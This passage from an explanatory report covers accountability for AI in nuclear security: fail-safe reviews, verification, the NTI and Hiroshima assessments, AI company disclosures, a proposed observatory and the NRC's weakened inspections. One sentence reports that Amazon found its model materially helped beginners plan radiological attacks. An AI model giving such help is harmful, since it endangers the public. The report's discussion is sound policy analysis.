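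A country can conduct a fail-safe review without negotiating with others, and preventing its own accidental launch makes everyone safer. NTI has held workshops on the idea with officials and experts from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan, but it doesn't name another state that has completed a review. In *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (*Arms Control Today*, 2024), Andreasen calls global "failsafe" the best way to reduce the risk of nuclear blunders, citing faster weapons and the few minutes leaders would have to decide.

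A gap as long as the one between the two American reviews would be a bigger problem for AI than it was for locks and switches. A software review could be out of date within a year, so governments would need to repeat at least the AI part of the review whenever they install or substantially change a model. A government could also use a secret review to reassure the public without fixing what the reviewers found.

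### An American commission

Shaw and colleagues recommend that Congress set up a national commission on nuclear security innovation. Specialists in nuclear security and new technology would advise on research, diplomacy and partnerships with companies, and study how adversaries might target the people who run the arsenal. For example, foreign governments may be able to buy or steal data from missile officers' phones, then use AI to send large numbers of officers false messages tailored to each person.

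The recommendation has a good precedent. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence urged the United States to affirm publicly that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same from Russia and China. The American promise followed in 2022. The previous nuclear policy review, from 2018, had not mentioned AI. A commission can therefore change policy within a couple of years, at least when the change is easy to make. Congress does not appear to have created the new commission.

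For the study behind the proposal, Shaw and colleagues interviewed 32 experts. They describe the range of answers and don't claim a consensus. They usually attribute a worry to "several" interviewees or to one, so readers can't tell how widely the others shared it. Most interviewees came from American institutions. They included NTI's co-chair, Ernest Moniz, and the investor Ray Rothrock, who also helped pay for the work. The interviews are useful for finding dangers that officials may have overlooked, but they can't show how likely those dangers are.

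Shaw and colleagues also want the government to bring commercial technology into nuclear work faster through new bodies, including one modelled on a space agency that emphasises speed. This could improve Cold War warning systems, but it could also put AI into use before a commission or a fail-safe review had studied it. Congress could avoid this conflict by requiring a review before new AI is used in nuclear command, while letting less sensitive projects go ahead.

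### Can anyone check a pledge?

The most serious objection to all these promises is that secrecy makes them hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether an AI program helped write a president's briefing. No government will let a rival inspect its nuclear command, because the inspection could reveal how to disable it. The Future of Life Institute admits that verification will be "particularly difficult". It proposes that countries first make sure their own operators can understand their AI, and leaves openness between countries to "a distant future".

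Cryptography may help a little. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna wants to prove to Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. Ben hides them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, and shows them again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be

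0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.000001, or one in a million

After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

One expert told Shaw and colleagues that electronic tags and such proofs might show that nuclear weapons remain in a declared area without revealing exactly where. Similar methods might show that forces have not gone on higher alert. It is harder to prove that a government is keeping a pledge about AI, because the pledge concerns how people work. A government might one day prove that a particular computer runs a program that auditors approved, but that would not rule out an adviser asking a different program for help.

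The objection is weaker for some proposals than for others. A country benefits from its own fail-safe review whether or not its rivals hold one. It also has a selfish reason to keep software from launching its missiles, since no leader wants to lose that power. The temptation to cheat is greater in warning and targeting, where AI offers speed and the existing promises are least precise. National auditors with security clearances can check warning and targeting systems, and legislators can ask for the results in private, as Congress did in 2024.

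Rules about visible behaviour would be easier for other countries to check. Su and colleagues cite agreements from 1972 and 1989 in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their forces. Governments could similarly agree to keep AI-guided drones away from one another's early-warning radars. Ukrainian drones have damaged such radars in Russia, and a country that can no longer detect incoming missiles may fear that a nuclear attack is coming. A breach would be easy to see, although the victim might struggle to prove who sent the drones. The public and independent groups can also check whether a government has published its policy on AI in nuclear command and whether it has held a review, even if the findings stay secret.

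## How can the public and independent groups hold the parties to account?

To hold someone to account, an outsider needs to know who owes a duty, what the duty is, whether they have carried it out, and what happens if they haven't. In nuclear security, secrecy often hides whether a duty has been carried out. A person who lives near the hypothetical site with the plutonium vault can't find out how well its AI alarm filter works, but may be able to find out whether the regulator requires tests of the filter, who runs them, and whether the government has ever invited foreign experts to visit.

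| Who answers | To whom | Evidence that outsiders may see | Consequence of a poor answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | National regulator | Licence documents, court cases, the seriousness of inspection findings | Penalty or loss of the licence |
| National regulator | Legislature, auditors and the public | Annual reports, published plans, budgets | Criticism, budget cuts or a new law |
| Government | Other governments and its own voters | Laws, treaty membership, visits by foreign experts | Usually embarrassment |
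| AI company | Regulators in some places, customers, the press | Safety frameworks and published test results | Fines under some laws, otherwise a damaged reputation |

Governments are the hardest to hold to account, because no international inspector can order a state to improve its nuclear security. Independent groups therefore rely mostly on publicity.

### Scores for governments

NTI has scored countries since 2012. NTI and a research company, Economist Enterprise, now publish three rankings:

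- The first covers how well 22 countries protect at least a kilogram of material that could be used in a bomb.
- Another covers how far 154 countries and areas with less material, or none, support international efforts against theft.
- The last covers how well 48 countries and areas protect nuclear facilities against sabotage.

For the NTI Index, researchers answer many questions about each country from public sources, and governments can comment on the data. The answers add up to a score between 0 and 100, with more weight on the issues NTI considers more important. Some of the score depends on things a security official can't control, such as corruption and armed conflict. Economist Impact's *2023 NTI Index EI Methodology* (2023) explains the scoring, so critics can check how the calculation works.

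*Falling Short in a Dangerous World* (2023), the sixth edition of NTI's Nuclear Security Index, reported the first overall decline. It called the countries with the greatest responsibility for preventing nuclear terrorism "derelict in their duty". NTI also found that the median score of countries with weapons-usable material had fallen by 2.5 points and that there had been almost no progress on insider threats since 2020.

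The next edition came out in September 2026. The United States fell 10 points to 66 and Russia fell 7 points to 47, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS. The American drop was the largest any country has had between editions. NTI (2026) attributes it mainly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's loss of independence, and Russia's drop mainly to suspended international cooperation and the production of more weapons-usable material.

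In 2025 the White House gave its budget office oversight of rulemaking at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and demanded faster licensing, according to the AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence*. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, wants federal policymakers to reverse this. The NRC's loss of independence matters for AI because the commission would have to judge AI alarm systems at American reactors. Technology companies' demand for electricity to run AI is also one source of pressure for new reactors. A White House spokesperson told E&E News that regulation had "stifled" nuclear power for decades.

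NTI's index doesn't score AI directly. For 2026, NTI rewrote its cyber security questions to cover modern ways of protecting sensitive digital equipment and checking its supply chain. Those questions could apply to an AI system at a nuclear site, but NTI's list of the main changes doesn't include AI.

Adding a question about AI would barely affect the rankings. Suppose cyber security counts for 6% of a country's score and an AI question for a tenth of that. A country that ignored AI would lose 0.6 of a point:

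100 × 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.6

The answer to a specific question would be more useful than the score. For example, NTI reported in October 2026 that only 12 of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities require a yearly cyber security assessment. NTI treats yearly checks as the bare minimum, partly because AI-powered attacks are advancing rapidly. A voter or journalist in one of the other 38 can ask the responsible minister why there is no such rule, and the minister can't plausibly call the question a threat to security.

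The index mostly shows what rules a country has. Its researchers can't see whether guards respond to alarms, so a country with excellent laws and careless guards could score well. Scores also change when NTI changes the questions. NTI recalculates earlier scores to keep them comparable, so a country's 2023 score in the latest edition may differ from the one NTI published in 2023.

Governments do pay attention to good scores. The United Arab Emirates, for example, publicised its fourth place in the 2026 sabotage ranking. Its score for security measures had risen from 66 to 86, partly because of stricter requirements for cyber security and staff vetting, according to Gulf News' *UAE jumps to fourth globally in nuclear security ranking*. This does not show that the ranking caused the stricter requirements, which the regulator might have adopted anyway.

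### The Hiroshima Report

A second assessment, the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026), covers events in 2025. The organisation, which has its office in the Hiroshima prefectural government, commissioned the report from a think tank, the Japan Institute of International Affairs. According to the institute, the report covers 34 countries and 78 items, of which 18 concern nuclear security and the rest disarmament and non-proliferation.

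NTI covers more countries and goes into more detail on security, while the Japanese assessment covers nuclear security alongside the same governments' record on nuclear weapons. The Japanese assessment looks at how states apply INFCIRC/225, whether they accept review missions, and how much weapons-usable material they hold. The world's total of this material rose slightly in 2025, to about 1,820 tonnes. Its nuclear security chapter has no heading on AI.

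The two assessments are only partly independent, which makes any agreement between them less convincing. Michiru Nishida of Nagasaki University sat on the Japanese research committee and also advised NTI on how to score the risks around nuclear sites. Both teams also rely largely on what governments and the IAEA publish, so a false official statement could mislead both.

### Promises that governments make to one another

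A government can also promise publicly to follow the IAEA's guidance. The nuclear security summits produced 11 joint statements by groups of states. Several later became IAEA information circulars that other states can join, according to the Arms Control Association's *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*. NTI urges all countries to subscribe to two of them, INFCIRC/869 on putting nuclear security measures into practice and INFCIRC/908 on insider threats.

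Revising IAEA guidance is difficult mainly because every member state has to agree, and a circular avoids that. A dozen governments could write one on AI and invite others to join. Subscribers would not have to wait for the treaty's review conference in 2027 to start declaring when they last reviewed their threat assessments.

The drawback is that a subscriber can do nothing and face no penalty. Under guidelines agreed in 1997, nine countries are supposed to publish their civil plutonium holdings each year. The Hiroshima researchers found that, as of December 2024, China had not reported since 2018. The United States had not published its 2024 figures by the end of 2025. Outsiders could easily spot these gaps because the promise was specific and had a date, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a government had broken a promise to "take AI into account".

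Support for such promises has weakened. In 2023, 11 countries with weapons-usable material scored lower on NTI's measure of international assurances than they had in 2020. NTI's *Recommendations* (2023) proposes reviving the promises.

Published summaries of peer reviews would be better evidence, because the reviewers have been inside the facilities. Suppose the country with the plutonium vault hosts a mission and then publishes one paragraph. In it, the government reports that the experts made 12 recommendations, three of them on computer security, and that it accepted ten. A thief learns almost nothing from this. Two years later, a member of parliament can ask how many of the ten the government has carried out and why it rejected the other two.

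### What AI companies and public agencies could publish

Jones argued in 2025 that efforts to govern AI, from national rules to companies' voluntary standards, lack accountability and verification. Companies' published frameworks help a little because outsiders can compare versions and see, for example, that Anthropic's current weapons thresholds no longer include nuclear weapons.

For nuclear security, an independent group could ask every large developer the same four questions each year:

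- Did the company test its newest model for help with nuclear theft, sabotage and attacks using radioactive sources?
- Who ran the tests, and who paid them?
- Did the model help, in broad terms, and what did the company change?
- How many warnings about possible nuclear crimes did it pass to the authorities?

None of the answers would reveal a dangerous prompt or the weakness of a site. The first question matters most, because a company that tests nothing has no bad results to publish. Amazon reported that its model materially helped beginners plan radiological attacks, and this should not make Amazon look worse than a competitor that never checked. The number of warnings is also hard to interpret, because a high figure could mean that many criminals use the model or that the company looks harder for them.

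Public agencies that buy AI should be accountable for it too. An executive order required the NRC to publish its *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which covers the agency's own use of AI. In September 2026 the NRC was preparing a new version and merging its boards for AI, data and investment, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. Caroline Carusone, the agency's chief AI officer, said success would mean that inspectors spend less time on administration and reviewers find information faster.

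Those are measures of speed. Carusone added that the NRC must not compromise the quality or independence of its decisions, but the agency would need another measure to show that it hasn't. It could publish how often human reviewers find that an AI summary left out something important. The agency's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, could check the figure. That office already lists planning for AI and assessing its impact among the agency's main challenges.

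An agency can safely publish that it uses AI to sort alarms, how often the system is tested and whether the testers are independent. It should usually keep the product's name and version secret, since an attacker could buy a copy and practise on it.

### An observatory for AI in the nuclear sector

The global observatory that Verma and Williams proposed in 2025 would start with a yearly survey of researchers, practitioners, regulators and students around the world. Verma, at the University of Michigan, and Williams, at the Australian National University, would also interview people they found through the survey and through their professional networks in the United States and Australia.

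They would put the results on a public website, along with news of regulation and material for general readers. At workshops, AI experts, nuclear experts and members of the public would discuss AI's benefits and dangers, and later try to agree on norms for its use. The proposal follows the example of an existing observatory for gene editing. Some organisations could not describe their uses of AI openly, so Verma and Williams would explore setting up a confidential review board to make recommendations and publish summaries of trends.

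The public's role is the most distinctive part of the plan. Verma and Williams think experts alone are steering AI in the nuclear sector, almost certainly towards plants that no longer need people to keep them safe. They point out that people have often improvised to stop a fault from becoming an accident. Residents near a proposed plant without operators might well want to discuss this before the design is final.

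A voluntary survey would give a distorted picture at first. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people at nuclear organisations use AI. If 30% of the users reply but only 10% of the others, the observatory receives 120 replies from users and 60 from non-users:

120 ÷ 180 ≈ 67%

The true share is 40%. If it rises to 50% the next year and people reply at the same rates, the survey will show 75%. The level is wrong both times, but the survey correctly shows an increase. A yearly survey would therefore be better at revealing change than at counting users. It might still miss the uses that matter most if staff who break their employer's rules by using a chatbot don't reply.

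The observatory would also have to avoid helping attackers. A public table of which plants use which vendor's software would show them where they could repeat a successful attack. Publishing only totals by type of use and region would avoid this, though people living near a particular plant would learn less.

Verma and Williams described the observatory as the next phase of their work and named neither a funder nor an opening date. In a related project, the research institute RAND Europe is working with the UK's AI Security Institute on indicators of how AI affects critical infrastructure, according to RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure*. The indicators cover how much an organisation relies on AI, what could make that reliance dangerous, and how well it is prepared for a failure. The detailed evidence comes from energy and water,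 and the project is not specifically about nuclear sites. It is intended for policymakers, regulators and operators, so it would not replace an observatory that also serves the public.

### What independent groups already do

Much of the work of independent groups is practical help, such as when VCDNP brought AI developers and nuclear specialists together. NTI reported that in 2025 it deepened its contacts with experts in China, which governments may find harder to do when relations are poor. The US National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design* describes a public webinar they organised on whether AI could help designers build security into new reactors.

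Independent groups also write text that governments can use, such as NTI's proposed wording for INFCIRC/225. Another independent group, the World Institute for Nuclear Security in Vienna, offers courses for managers and regulators. NTI wants governments to give the institute money and staff.

Helping governments can conflict with holding them to account. A group that needs a ministry's officials at its next workshop has a reason to soften its criticism of that ministry. It helps to have some organisations that work with officials and others that are free to criticise them.

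### The dispute over mock attacks

Publicity has changed security practice at American nuclear plants. In the late 1990s, the NRC ran exercises in which a mock attack force tested each plant's guards. The NRC provided the attackers and used intelligence information to choose the scenarios, and contractors from the US special forces helped. The agency then stopped the programme but had to reinstate it once the dispute became public, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*.

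The industry wanted plants to run their own exercises while the NRC only observed. The public dispute saved the tests, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 Congress gave them a firmer basis by requiring inspections led by the NRC, with a simulated attack at every operating power reactor every three years.

In April 2026 the NRC announced that it would phase out even these inspections, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026). The group has long campaigned for stricter nuclear regulation and strongly opposes the change, so both this account and its account of the earlier dispute come from a critic. Still, these events suggest that publicity can quickly restore a safeguard against weak security, but that somebody has to keep watching afterwards.

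Who runs a test will matter even more for AI. Suppose there are ten ways to approach a fence, and an AI filter detects 99% of intruders who use any of nine of them but only half of those who use the tenth. An operator that chooses its own scenarios might test only the nine and honestly report a 99% detection rate. An independent team that studies the software would look for the approach that the filter detects poorly.

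A weak regulator can hurt the industry too. At a February 2026 meeting, experts discussed the risk that the public would lose confidence in the NRC and so in nuclear power. They suggested that industry bodies, including the Nuclear Energy Institute, could publicly support a strong, independent regulator, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026). The institute, a lobby group, had argued for self-run exercises.

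### Money, secrecy and reach

Independent groups rely on outside funding, which can create conflicts of interest. The Frontier Model Forum and Canada's foreign ministry, for example, have each paid for VCDNP meetings on AI. A private foundation, the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, supported NTI's 2023 index. Private funding avoids the most obvious conflicts, but NTI released the 2026 edition together with Britain's energy department, according to NTI's *Agenda for a New Era of Leadership* (2026). NTI scores Britain, so readers may reasonably wonder whether it would have held a joint release with a country it had just marked down.

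Independent groups usually answer concerns about their funding by disclosing it. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy lists its partners and says it clearly marks the rare projects that have a sponsor. Disclosure lets readers judge a conclusion with the sponsor in mind, but it can't show them which questions the group decided not to ask. Several funders with different interests help more, as does publishing the data so that a rival can repeat the work. A group that takes money from AI companies could also let someone else choose which models it examines.

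Secrecy is a harder problem. Britain's National Risk Register covers 95 risks, but a minister quoted by Pashby said it leaves out the most sensitive ones.

Reviewers with security clearances can partly bridge this gap. Parliament could appoint an engineer to read the secret test results for the vault's alarm filter and say publicly whether an independent team tried to defeat the filter in the past year, and whether the operator has fixed every serious weakness the team found. If some remain unfixed, the reviewer could tell parliament privately and publish that answer after the repair, with a deadline so that the operator can't delay for ever. The public would still have to trust the reviewer, and the government could refuse or withdraw the clearance. Parliament should therefore choose the reviewer, who should be free to announce that the government has blocked access.

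Independent groups also have little influence in many countries. NTI covers 175 countries and Taiwan, but it studies most of them from a distance. North Korea (25 points) and Iran (31) scored lowest among the 22 countries with weapons-usable material, and a low score is unlikely to embarrass either into changing. Opportunities to meet officials have shrunk too. After Russia invaded Ukraine, a new international forum against nuclear terrorism replaced an older one. The new forum has 63 members, compared with 89 in the old one, and does not include Russia, China or India.

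NTI tries to widen its view by consulting experts in countries such as Argentina, India, Nigeria and South Africa. Local experts and journalists could also use its answers about their own country, which are free to read, to question officials in their own language, but only where it is safe to do so.
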